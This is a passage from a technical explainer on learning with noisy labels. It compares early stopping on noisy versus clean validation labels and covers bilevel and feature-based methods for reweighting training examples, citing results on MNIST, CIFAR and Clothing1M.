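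The comparison doesn't include clean validation, so it can't show directly how much clean labels would have helped. It also covers only one small architecture and artificial noise. Baygorrea and Gomes extended it to Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and to flip noise. There, using 1,000 noisy labels lost an average of 0.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST. But their flip noise went no higher than 40%, so the correct label was always the most common. They leave open whether the results carry over to larger networks and real label errors.

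### What accuracy on noisy labels measures

Suppose a network has clean accuracy $a$ on new images, and uniform noise with rate $r$ corrupts the labels of those images. There are two ways for a prediction to match the noisy label. If the prediction is right, it matches when the label is uncorrupted, which has probability $1-r$. If the prediction is wrong, it matches when the noise happened to produce that same wrong class, which has probability $r/(K-1)$ with $K$ classes. The expected noisy accuracy is therefore

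$$\tilde a = a(1-r) + (1-a)\frac{r}{K-1} = \frac{r}{K-1} + a\left(1 - \frac{rK}{K-1}\right)$$

Expected noisy accuracy is a linear function of clean accuracy, regardless of which mistakes the network makes. It increases with clean accuracy as long as the noise rate $r$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. Below that threshold, the model with the highest expected noisy accuracy also has the highest clean accuracy, so it can be found without knowing the noise rate.

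However, the slope can be very shallow. For ten classes and 80% noise it is 0.11, so a perfect classifier scores 20% on noisy labels and one that is always wrong scores 8.9%. In the MNIST experiment, when clean accuracy fell from 86.3% to 20.0%, noisy accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.1%. With 500 noisy labels, the standard error of a score near 18% is 1.7 points, so a fall of 7.4 points is easy to detect. But two neighbouring epochs with clean accuracies of 86% and 83% differ by only 0.3 points on noisy labels, which is too little to detect with 500 labels. This is why small noisy validation sets avoided the large fall in accuracy at 80% noise but still lost a few points.

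### How many noisy labels is a clean label worth?

Subtracting $r/(K-1)$ from noisy accuracy and dividing by the slope gives clean accuracy. When the slope is 0.11, the division multiplies the standard error by nine. For a network with 86% clean accuracy, 1,000 noisy labels give an estimate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, while 1,000 clean labels give 1.1. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, matching the clean estimate takes about 100 times as many noisy labels.

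The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label rises steeply with the noise rate. At the same 86% accuracy, it is about 3 at 20% noise, 7 at 40%, 17 at 60% and 39 at 72% (which some papers report as 80%).

Estimating accuracy this way also requires knowing the noise rate. If the noisy accuracy is 18.4%, a noise rate of 80% implies a clean accuracy of 86%, but a noise rate of 78% implies only 73%. Noisy labels can therefore be useless for reporting the network's accuracy even when they are good enough to choose an epoch.

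Choosing between two checkpoints is easier than measuring the accuracy of either one, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose one checkpoint is right about an image and the other is wrong. When 80% of labels are wrong, the image's label matches the right answer with probability 0.20, the wrong answer with probability 0.089, and neither the rest of the time. If the two checkpoints have similar accuracy, a clean label is therefore as useful as about 23 noisy ones, or more if the checkpoints often give different wrong answers. Roughly 200 clean images should then choose an epoch as well as 5,000 noisy ones did on MNIST, although this is a calculation for uniform noise and not an experimental result.

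### When the ranking reverses

With two classes, the slope of noisy accuracy against clean accuracy is $1-2r$, where $r$ is the noise rate, so it is negative when most labels are wrong. At 60% noise, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy scores 42% on noisy labels, while one with 70% clean accuracy scores 46%. Stopping at the highest noisy accuracy would therefore select the epoch with the lowest clean accuracy, and a bigger noisy validation set would make that error more likely. At exactly 50% noise, every classifier has an expected score of 50% on noisy labels.

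Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, tested the threshold by comparing early stopping on clean and noisy validation labels. On Fashion-MNIST with uniform noise, both gave nearly the same test accuracy up to a noise rate of 90%, then diverged immediately. On MNIST with non-uniform noise, they diverged at 33%, where a wrong label became the most likely one for some images.

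### Guarantees for other kinds of noise

Toner and Storkey prove that uniform noise below the threshold is the only kind for which the model most accurate on noisy labels is always the most accurate on clean labels, regardless of the data or the models compared. For any other kind, someone could construct a set of models for which ranking by noisy accuracy gives the wrong order.

Under flip noise, two networks whose clean accuracies differ by 33 points can have the same accuracy on noisy labels. Suppose 40% of each class's labels change to one partner class. One network is right on 50% of images and always answers with the partner class when it is wrong, so its noisy accuracy is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%. Another network is right on 83% of images and never answers with the partner class, so its noisy accuracy is 0.83 × 0.6, or about 50%. Toner and Storkey's worst-case bound for flip noise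 gives the same 33-point difference for this case.

Chen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, with three conditions:

- The noise depends only on an image's class, so a single noise matrix describes it.
- In each row of the matrix, the diagonal entry is the largest, so the correct label is the most common one for every class.
- The set of available classifiers includes one that is perfect on clean labels.

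The perfect classifier then has the highest possible noisy accuracy, which is one minus the noise rate $\varepsilon$. They also bound how bad a classifier $h$ can be if its noisy accuracy falls short of that maximum:

$$1 - a(h) \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon) - \tilde a(h)}{\min_{i \ne j}(T_{ii} - T_{ij})}$$

The denominator is the smallest margin by which the correct label is more likely than any wrong label. In the flip-noise example it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A noisy accuracy of 50% is 10 points below the maximum, so the clean error could be as high as 0.1 / 0.2 = 50%. The theorem is useful for nearly perfect classifiers, but it doesn't guarantee that noisy accuracy ranks mediocre ones correctly, and most checkpoints under heavy noise are mediocre.

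Toner and Storkey relax the third condition slightly. They allow noise that varies between images, as long as it never changes which label is most likely, and they require the list to contain a classifier that makes the best possible prediction for every image. They point out that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier.

A second theorem from Chen and colleagues covers sampling error. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, a fixed classifier's measured noisy accuracy has at least a 99% chance of being no more than 4.8 points above its true noisy accuracy. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing models. That is reasonable at low noise rates, but the same gap in noisy accuracy corresponds to a larger gap in clean accuracy as noise increases. With ten classes and uniform noise, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to about 6 points of clean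 accuracy at 20% noise and 43 points at 80%. The theorem also applies only to a single fixed classifier, whereas early stopping picks the best of many.

### How noisy early stopping does in practice

Neural networks did much better than the worst case. Toner and Storkey trained networks with six loss functions on ten noisy versions of image datasets, and stopped after ten epochs without improvement. In 93% of these settings, early stopping with noisy validation labels either beat early stopping with clean ones or had an overlapping error range. This also held for uneven noise, and they say their theory doesn't explain why.

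The criterion for a match is generous, though. Each result is an average of three runs, and the more those runs vary, the more easily two results overlap and count as a match. On one dataset of handwritten characters, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% with a standard deviation of 27.9 points and clean stopping averaged 75.1%, yet the two count as equivalent.

How well noisy labels can select a model also depends on the candidates. Toner and Storkey fitted decision trees of increasing depth to a dataset with 42% flip noise and chose the depth with the best noisy accuracy. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18 points below that of the best tree. When they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. A plausible reason is that a network's checkpoints differ mostly in how much they have memorised, and memorising individual wrong labels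 lowers both accuracies on new images.

Stopping too early can reduce accuracy even when the validation labels are clean. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training for the full schedule beat stopping with either clean or noisy validation labels for all six loss functions. With one noise-corrected loss, full training reached 89.6%, compared with 85.4% when stopping with clean labels and 84.6% with noisy ones. The patience of ten epochs was probably too short. Toner and Storkey note that test accuracy can fall and then rise again, and that at noise rates around 5% the second peak can be higher. If computing time allows, it is safer to finish the run and then choose among the saved checkpoints.

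### When errors depend on the image

Noisy validation is most fragile when some images are much more likely to be mislabelled than others. Suppose half the images in a ten-class problem are easy and always labelled correctly, while the other half are hard and have 80% uniform noise, so the overall noise rate is 40%. Consider two networks:

| | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
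|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 52% |
| Network B | 70% | 80% | 75% | 44% |

B is better, but its advantage is on the hard images, where accuracy measured on noisy labels barely reflects it. Toner and Storkey's general formula accounts for this with an extra term, the covariance between a network's accuracy on an image and that image's noise rate. If this covariance is the same for every candidate, noisy labels give the same ranking as clean ones, but large enough differences reverse it.

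The reversal also occurs with trained networks. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with 40% instance-dependent label noise, and put the same kind of noise in the 50,000 validation labels. They trained one classifier with co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other. They started the other from a network pre-trained on images without labels and deliberately regularised it less, expecting it to perform worse with this noise.

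| | Clean labels | Noisy labels | 10% of images relabelled | 20% of images relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| Pre-trained without labels | 65.8% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Anyone relying on the noisy labels would have chosen the classifier that was four points worse. The noisy scores varied by only about 0.1 points between repetitions, so chance in a small sample doesn't explain the wrong choice. The noise matrix would have looked safe, because the correct label was still the most common one for every class. The noisy labels favored the worse classifier because the assumption that errors depend only on the class was false.

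For clean accuracies of 69.9% and 65.8%, the uniform-noise formula predicts noisy accuracies of 43.3% and 41.0%. Both classifiers scored higher than predicted, the better one by 2.6 points and the worse one by 5.5. The worse classifier had probably either learned more of the labellers' mistakes or been right more often on images that had kept their correct labels. In a separate run with 40% uniform noise, the co-teaching classifier had a clean accuracy of 73.3%. The formula predicts a noisy accuracy of 45.2%, which is what Bernhardt and colleagues measured.

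They then relabelled the validation images that a model flagged as most likely to be wrong. After they had relabelled 10% of the images, the better classifier scored higher, but only by 0.07 points, which is within the variation between repetitions. At 20%, or 10,000 images, the gap was a clearer 0.6 points. Choosing between these two classifiers with a random clean set would take far fewer labels. With 1,000 clean images, the better one would score higher about 98% of the time, even if their mistakes were independent.

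This example compares two training methods, which is harder than choosing among epochs of a single run. Two methods can fit different kinds of label error, while neighbouring checkpoints have mostly fit the same errors. Noisy labels are therefore more reliable for deciding when to stop than for deciding which method to use. Neither use is safe everywhere, and a later section covers some language tasks where weakly labelled validation has failed.

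Doctors tend to mislabel medical images when the case is ambiguous. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, imitated such errors by training a classifier on clean images and using its predictions to corrupt the labels of others. They drew each wrong label from the incorrect classes that the classifier rated as plausible. Across seven datasets, the ten methods they tested for handling label noise performed substantially worse under heavy noise and under real clinical label errors. A validation set with errors of this kind would credit a network for making the same mistakes, which a clean set should expose.

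### Stopping without validation labels

Label Wave uses no held-out images at all. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch:

$$PC_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i^{\,t} \ne \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\right]$$

Here $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the prediction for image $i$ after epoch $t$. The method averages this count over the last few epochs and stops at the average's first minimum, again with some patience.

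Yuan and colleagues explain the minimum as follows. While the network learns patterns that many images share, its predictions stabilise and the count falls. When it starts to fit wrong labels, each adjustment disturbs its predictions on other images, including correctly labelled ones, and the count rises. Much later, once the network has memorised most labels, its predictions stabilise again. The first minimum should therefore come just before memorisation does serious damage.

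On CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise or 20% to 80% uniform noise, Label Wave chose an epoch whose test accuracy was within one point of the best in the run. The gaps are approximate, because in two other rows of the results Label Wave's choice has higher test accuracy than the best epoch, which is impossible within a single run. The network can also be poor even when the epoch is well chosen. At 80% uniform noise, the best epoch had a test accuracy of 37.5% and Label Wave's choice had 37.1%.

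Yuan and colleagues also found that Label Wave beat validation on held-out noisy data. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when they held out 5% of the training data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Much of that advantage comes from training on more images. Using a separate clean set leaves all the noisy images available for training, so the result is weak evidence about how Label Wave compares with clean validation.

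Label Wave still requires choosing how much to smooth. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments at 80% noise, it lost 1.1 points with no smoothing, 3.0 with a three-epoch average and 5.6 with a five-epoch average, because smoothing delayed the stop while accuracy was falling quickly. They used clean labels to find that no smoothing was best. Yuan and colleagues say that the method may find no stopping point when there is little or no label noise, although early stopping matters less then.

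Label Wave also can't detect that a network has learned the wrong answers. If 60% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong, the predictions settle and fluctuate just as they would if 40% were wrong and the class names were swapped. The method therefore stops at the same epoch and returns a network that misclassifies most examples.

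## How can a clean set weight training examples?

With early stopping, the network still learns from all 50,000 images, including the mislabeled ones, until training ends. Reweighting instead multiplies each image's loss by a weight, so an image with weight 0 has no influence on the network. Giving the 10,000 correctly labeled images a weight of 1 and the others 0 would remove the label noise, but we don't know which labels are correct, so the method has to infer good weights from the 1,000 clean images.

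We use "weight" for $q_i$, the number that multiplies the loss of training image $i$. The network's adjustable numbers, $w$, are also often called weights, but we call them parameters.

### Two nested problems

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, define the best weights as those that give the trained network the lowest loss on the clean set:

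$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_j^{\text{clean}}\big(w^*(q)\big), \qquad w^*(q) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

The second expression is ordinary training on the $N$ noisy images with fixed weights. The first is a search for the weights, with each candidate evaluated on the $M$ clean images. Nesting one optimisation inside another is called bilevel optimisation. The weights can't be negative, because minimising the weighted loss would then favour a larger loss on some images, which tends to make training unstable.

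An exact solution would take a full training run for every candidate set of weights. With 50,000 free weights, the method could also easily overfit the 1,000 clean images.

### The one-step method

Ren and colleagues' method replaces the full training run with a single gradient step and computes new weights for every batch:

1. Draw a batch of noisy training images and a batch of clean images.
2. Write a trial update in which each training image has an undecided weight $\epsilon_i$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of image $i$'s loss, the trial parameters are $\hat w(\epsilon) = w - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i g_i$.
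3. Compute the loss on the clean batch at the trial parameters.
4. Find the derivative of that loss with respect to each $\epsilon_i$, at $\epsilon = 0$. A negative derivative means that giving the image more weight would lower the clean loss.
5. Reverse the sign of each derivative, and replace any negative result with zero.
6. Divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If they are all zero, leave them at zero.
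7. Go back to the original parameters and make the real update with these weights.

The method then discards the weights, so an image can have a high weight in one epoch and zero in the next.

The derivative in step 4 has a simple form. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i} L_{\text{clean}}\Big(w - \alpha \sum_k \epsilon_k g_k\Big)\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_i$$

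where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the average gradient on the clean batch. Before normalisation, the weight is therefore proportional to $\max(0,\ g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_i)$. An image counts to the extent that learning from it would also reduce the clean loss.

Take a network with just two parameters, a clean gradient of (1, 0) and three training images:

| Training gradient | Dot product with (1, 0) | Weight |
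|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (−0.6, 0.5) | −0.6 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The positive dot products add up to 1, so normalising doesn't change them. The weighted gradient is (0.68, −0.02), while the plain average of the three is (0.13, −0.07). For a small step, the reweighted update lowers the clean loss about five times as fast as the plain average does.

The dot product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions. An image with gradient (0.08, 0.02) would get a tenth of the first image's weight, even though their gradients point the same way. Images that the network already classifies confidently have small gradients, so the weight goes mostly to images that are helpful and not yet learned.

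### Why wrong labels get low weights

For a fully connected network, Ren and colleagues show that the dot product is a sum over layers. Each layer's term is the similarity between the two images' inputs to the layer multiplied by the similarity between their gradients at its output.

The last layer of the running example shows how this catches a wrong label. As the first section showed, an image's gradient early in training is about −0.9 on the score of its labelled class and 0.1 on each of the others. The dot product of two such gradients is 0.9 if the labels match and −0.1 if they don't. Now take a training image of a cat. Let $s$ be its average feature similarity to the clean cats, and $s'$ its similarity to the clean images of every other class. With equal numbers of clean images per class, the last layer's contribution is

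$$\text{labelled "cat": } 0.09\,(s - s') \qquad\qquad \text{labelled "dog": } -0.01\,(s - s')$$

If a training image of a cat looks more like the clean cats than like the other clean images, the correct label gets a positive weight and a wrong one gets zero. This calculation doesn't use the noise rate, so a clean set can help even when the most common label is wrong.

The calculation also points to two weaknesses. The wrong label's score is only just below zero, so the randomness of small batches will push many wrong labels above zero. At 80% noise, there are four mislabelled images for every correctly labelled one. A more basic problem is a cat that looks like a dog, which is the kind of image people tend to mislabel. If its features are as similar to the clean dogs as to the clean cats, the label "dog" scores nearly as high as "cat".

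### The cost of looking one step ahead

Each reweighted step involves a trial update, a pass over the clean batch, a second derivative and the real update. Ren and colleagues estimate that training takes about three times as long as usual, or less with a smaller clean batch. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) describes this kind of overhead as prohibitive for large language models. A later section covers the alternatives.

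Extra weight on an image can also lower the clean loss after one step but raise it by the end of training. If the inner problem were solved exactly, the benefit of a little more weight on image $i$ would be $g_{\text{clean}}^\top H^{-1} g_i$ instead of the one-step score $g_{\text{clean}}^\top g_i$. Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, the clean gradient is (1, 1) and a training gradient is (1, −0.5). The one-step score is 0.5, so the image gets a positive weight. The long-run score is 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, so the image should get none. The scores differ because the image does its harm in the second direction, where the loss is nearly flat and a single step shows little of the harm.

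*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) groups the alternatives into three families. The first differentiates through many training steps, which takes a lot of memory. The second uses the formula with $H^{-1}$, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The third rewrites the nested problem as a single problem with a constraint. The paper's method approximates $H^{-1}$ layer by layer, and it consistently beat one-step weighting in experiments with models up to the size of BERT, a 2018 language model.

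Ren and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, their one-step method never increases the clean loss. The proof assumes a smooth loss with bounded gradients, a clean batch that contains the whole clean set, and a training set that includes the clean images. It leaves out the normalisation step and drops a factor of the batch size in one inequality, so the guarantee needs a smaller step size than the theorem allows. Even the corrected guarantee covers only the loss on the clean images used for weighting, so a network that had memorised those 1,000 images would satisfy it.

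### The 2018 experiments

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, using 1,000 clean images and a large network. They also tested it with 40% background noise, which changes labels from every class to a single "background" class to imitate annotators who overlook objects. For that test they used 100 clean images and a smaller network.

| Test accuracy | Uniform noise | Background noise |
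|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97% | 59.54% |
| Random weights | 86.06% | 69.51% |
| Clean images only | 46.64% | 15.90% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.66% | 82.82% |
| Reweighting | 86.92% | 86.73% |

Under uniform noise, a baseline with random weights achieved 18 of the 19 points that reweighting gained over ordinary training, which suggests that most of the gain did not depend on clean labels. For each batch, this baseline drew a random number for every image, replaced negative numbers with zero and normalised the rest to get the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which makes memorisation harder. About half of each batch drops out at random, but right and wrong labels are treated alike on average, so the most common label for each class is still the correct one.

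A large improvement over ordinary training is therefore not evidence that a method has identified which labels are wrong. Random weights are the fairer baseline, and the clean set added about 0.9 points over them. On CIFAR-100 it added 3.3 points, and the reweighted result had a 95% margin of error of about 2 points.

Background noise is a better test because all the wrong labels are the same class, and random weights can't remove that bias. Reweighting beat random weights by 17 points. Its advantage was smaller over fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on the clean images. When Ren and colleagues stopped ordinary training early and then fine-tuned, they reached 85.19% on CIFAR-10, 1.5 points behind reweighting. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 4 points.

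Ren and colleagues also varied the size of the clean set, using CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed to class 3. Cutting it to 15 images lowered the accuracy of reweighting by only about 2 points, and going beyond 100 brought no improvement. Fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images and matched reweighting only at around 1,000. They conclude that the clean set works more like a regulariser than like data for fitting parameters. The noise in this test is unusually simple, though. Every wrong label is a 3, so a method can do well just by giving less weight to examples with that label. Fifteen images may be enough to learn this, but they are unlikely to be enough when errors differ from class to class.

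None of these experiments had mostly wrong labels. Ren and colleagues tested up to 50% noise, where their method's accuracy was about 6 points lower than with no noise, while ordinary training lost more than 40 points.

Later work on bilevel methods has used much higher noise rates, but often with clean sets that are not small. *SGHA* (2026) corrupts 50%, 90% or 99% of 38,500 training labels and measures how much weight remains on the corrupted examples. It uses 15,750 clean validation examples, about 40 times the number of training labels left uncorrupted at the 99% rate. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) notes that much of the literature uses training and validation sets of roughly equal size. Its own test is closer to the problem here, because it uses only 100 clean examples alongside 5,000 handwritten digits with up to 80% of their labels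 corrupted.

### Learning a function from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small second network that takes an image's current training loss and returns a weight between 0 and 1. This network has one hidden layer of 100 units, so it has about 300 parameters, compared with 50,000 separate weights.

Training again uses a trial update, but the clean loss now adjusts the small network's parameters, $\Theta$. If $V(\ell;\Theta)$ is the weight for an image with loss $\ell$, the update is

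$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \frac{\alpha\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(g_{\text{clean}} \cdot g_i\right) \frac{\partial V(\ell_i;\Theta)}{\partial \Theta}$$

where $\beta$ is the small network's step size and $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean gradient after the trial update. The same dot product does the work. If images with a loss near 2.4 mostly pull against the clean set, the curve drops around 2.4, and every image with a similar loss gets less weight.

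The curve draws on evidence from many images, so its weights are steadier. When Shu and colleagues tracked ten mislabelled images in a test with 40% uniform noise, their method's weights settled while the one-step method's kept fluctuating. The learned curves were also easy to interpret. Under uniform noise, the curve fell as the loss rose, so images with suspect labels counted less. When the labels were correct but class sizes were very unequal, the curve rose, giving more weight to the rare classes. On the Clothing1M shopping photographs, it rose and then fell, favouring images that were difficult but not implausible.

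A curve of this kind works only if right and wrong labels have different losses. Under 80% uniform noise, a network that has learned the pattern of the labels has a loss of 1.61 on correct labels and 2.42 on wrong ones, which a falling curve can separate. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", the losses are closer together, at 0.51 and 0.92. Once the network has memorised the labels, every loss is near zero and the curve can't separate right labels from wrong ones.

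The restriction also means that a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual cat gets the same weight as a mislabelled dog if their losses are equal. The one-step method could distinguish them by the directions of their gradients. A single curve also can't treat classes differently, even if only one class has unreliable labels. *CMW-Net* (2022), a successor, therefore makes the weighting depend on class.

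Shu and colleagues compared the methods using 1,000 clean images. The method by Hendrycks and colleagues in the table is loss correction, which estimates a noise matrix from the clean set. The next section covers loss correction.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Fine-tuning | One-step weights | Meta-Weight-Net | Loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 53.1% | 78.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
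| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 30.9% | 38.2% | 48.2% | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 70.8% | 74.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 43.0% | 46.4% | 51.0% | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| CIFAR-100, no noise | 80.0% | 80.9% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 73.8% |

Meta-Weight-Net did best under uniform noise but did worse than loss correction under flip noise, where losses separate right from wrong labels less well. The tests used easier versions of both kinds of noise. Uniform corruption redrew labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so the true noise rate for CIFAR-10 was 54%. Flip noise divided each class's errors between two other classes.

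The last row shows that reweighting can do harm. When the CIFAR-100 labels were all correct, one-step weights cost 7 points compared with ordinary training. The method sets many useful images to zero simply because their gradients happen to disagree with a small clean batch. Meta-Weight-Net lost only about 1 point. (A later section covers a version by Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, that works without clean labels.)

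### Why the weighting signal fades

Early stopping may still be necessary, although Ren and colleagues reported that their method didn't need it. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, October 2025) gives a theoretical analysis of a one-step method that keeps its weights from one update to the next, and finds that the method eventually loses its ability to pick out wrong labels.

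They study two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with squared loss and a very wide network whose predictions all start at zero. Let $u_i$ be the network's prediction for training image $i$ minus its label, and $u_j^{\text{clean}}$ the same for clean image $j$. To a close approximation, each weight changes by

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \beta\, u_i \sum_{j=1}^{m} K(x_i, x_j)\, u_j^{\text{clean}}$$

and the method then clips it to between 0 and 1. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two images' outputs depend on the network's parameters. If $K$ is large and positive, a step that raises the output for one image also raises it for the other. The constant $\beta$ is the product of the step sizes for the weights and for the network. Keeping it fixed while the network's step size is small lets the weights settle before the network has learned much.

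The main assumption is that $K$ is greater than some positive number $\gamma$ for any two images of the same correct class, and less than $-\gamma$ for any two images of different correct classes. Training then has three phases.

**Alignment.** At the start every prediction is zero, so $u_i u_j^{\text{clean}}$ is +1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they don't. Suppose a +1 image has similarity 0.5 to a clean +1 image and −0.5 to a clean −1 image. If its label is correct, both terms are +0.5 and its weight rises. If its label is wrong, both are −0.5 and its weight falls. Every clean image moves the weights in the right direction, so after about $1/(m\beta\gamma)$ updates all the correctly labelled images have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Doubling the number of clean images halves the number of updates needed.

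During filtering, the network learns only from correct labels, so its errors on the clean set shrink. Its predictions also move further from the wrong labels, so $u_i$ keeps the same sign for mislabelled images and their weights stay at zero.

Every term in the sum contains the network's error on a clean image. Once the network fits the clean set, these errors are close to zero, and the small inaccuracies in the approximation are larger than they are. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the weights of mislabelled images stay at zero. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, these weights rose slowly late in training.

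The one-step method may be even more vulnerable, because it rescales each batch's weights to add up to 1. When the clean gradient has almost vanished, this rescaling magnifies the random differences that remain.

When the loss on the clean images used for weighting approaches zero, the weights are no longer informative. Early stopping should rely on a few hundred clean images that are not used for weighting.

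The theorem sets no upper limit on the noise rate, which agrees with the last-layer calculation above. But its assumption about $K$ is very strong. If it held, the noisy labels would be unnecessary, because every image could be classified correctly by adding up its similarities to the clean +1 images and subtracting its similarities to the clean −1 images. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues relax the assumption in two ways. In the first, similarities need only be above or below some common value $\mu$, as long as the errors on the clean set average almost zero. In the second, the images' features are centred first, though the argument for this version covers only the first update. Their histograms of $K$ support the relaxed versions for handwritten digits, which are much easier to separate than blurry trucks and automobiles. The theory explains well why the signal appears and fades, but it doesn't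 show that reweighting works on hard images.

### A cheaper method based on features

Since the weights depend mainly on similarity to the clean images, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues compute that similarity directly and avoid the trial update. Their feature-based reweighting takes each image's features from the network's second-to-last layer and does the following:

1. Subtract the clean set's average features from the features of every image.
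2. Take the dot product of each training image with each clean image, and average the results by class.
3. Subtract the second-highest class average, so that only the most similar class stays above zero on average.
4. Multiply similarities to clean images with the same label by $\lambda_+$ and the others by $-\lambda_-$, and add everything up.
5. Move the image's weight in the direction of the total and clip it to between 0 and 1.

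(The published formula for the last step subtracts the total, which would lower the weights of correctly labelled images. The theory requires adding it.)

With the suggested coefficients, $\lambda_+ = 1$ and $\lambda_- = 1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, the subtraction in step 3 always cancels out if the clean set is balanced. Suppose there are three classes and a cat image's average similarities are 0.6 to cats, 0.1 to dogs and −0.7 to ships. Step 3 changes these to 0.5, 0 and −0.8. For each clean image per class, the total is 0.9 if the label is "cat", 0.15 if it is "dog" and −1.05 if it is "ship", which are the original similarities multiplied by 1.5. A cat image labelled "dog" therefore gets more weight, because it looks more like a dog than the average clean image does. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues recommend changing the coefficients gradually during training, and lowering $\lambda_-$ would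 reduce this problem.

They tested the method with 2,000 clean images and compared it with Meta-Weight-Net at both its last and its best epoch:

| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 87.0% | 85.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% uniform | 78.2% | 74.5% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% flip | 85.0% | 77.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
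| CIFAR-100, 20% uniform | 58.7% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% uniform | 42.5% | 46.5% | 58.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% flip | 42.7% | 45.3% | 53.4% | 73.2% |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4 and 12 points from its best epoch to its last, which fits the prediction that weighting stops protecting the network late in training. Shu and colleagues may have missed the decline because they trained for only 40 epochs under uniform noise. A Meta-Weight-Net stopped at the right time comes within 2 points of the feature-based method on CIFAR-10 but is 6 to 20 points behind on CIFAR-100.

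The feature-based method used 2,000 checked images, while most of the other methods in the comparison use no clean labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, it still did no better than FINE, which selects examples without a clean set (87.0% against 87.3%). Its advantage was large on CIFAR-100 with flip noise, at 73.2% against 61.7%. Its gains were smaller on real label errors. It scored 85.6% on the noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10, where the best competitor scored 83.8%, and 74.2% on Clothing1M, where ordinary training scored 68.9%.

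No test used more than 50% noise. The flip noise on CIFAR-10 affected only five of the ten classes, so the overall noise rate was about 20%.

### Do weights change the final network?

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some overparameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples, reweighting leads to the same final model as ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This seems to rule out any lasting benefit from reweighting. The paper studies shifts between training and test data, but its argument doesn't depend on where the labels come from.

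A linear model with three parameters and two training examples shows why. The prediction for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$, and training starts from $w = (0, 0, 0)$ with squared loss. The first input is (1, 0, 0) with the correct label 1. The second is (0, 1, 0) with the wrong label −1. Each gradient step adds a multiple of one or both inputs, so the third parameter stays at 0. The only reachable point that fits both labels is $w = (1, -1, 0)$, and training ends there whether the examples are weighted 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.99 and 0.01. The low weight only makes the model take about 99 times as long to fit the wrong label as the right one.

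The general proof works the same way. If the training inputs are linearly independent, the updates can reach exactly one set of parameters that fits every label, and the weights affect only how the parameters get there. Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks with squared loss, showing that the gap between the reweighted and ordinary networks' outputs shrinks to zero as the width grows. Penalising large parameter changes doesn't help much unless the penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training labels.

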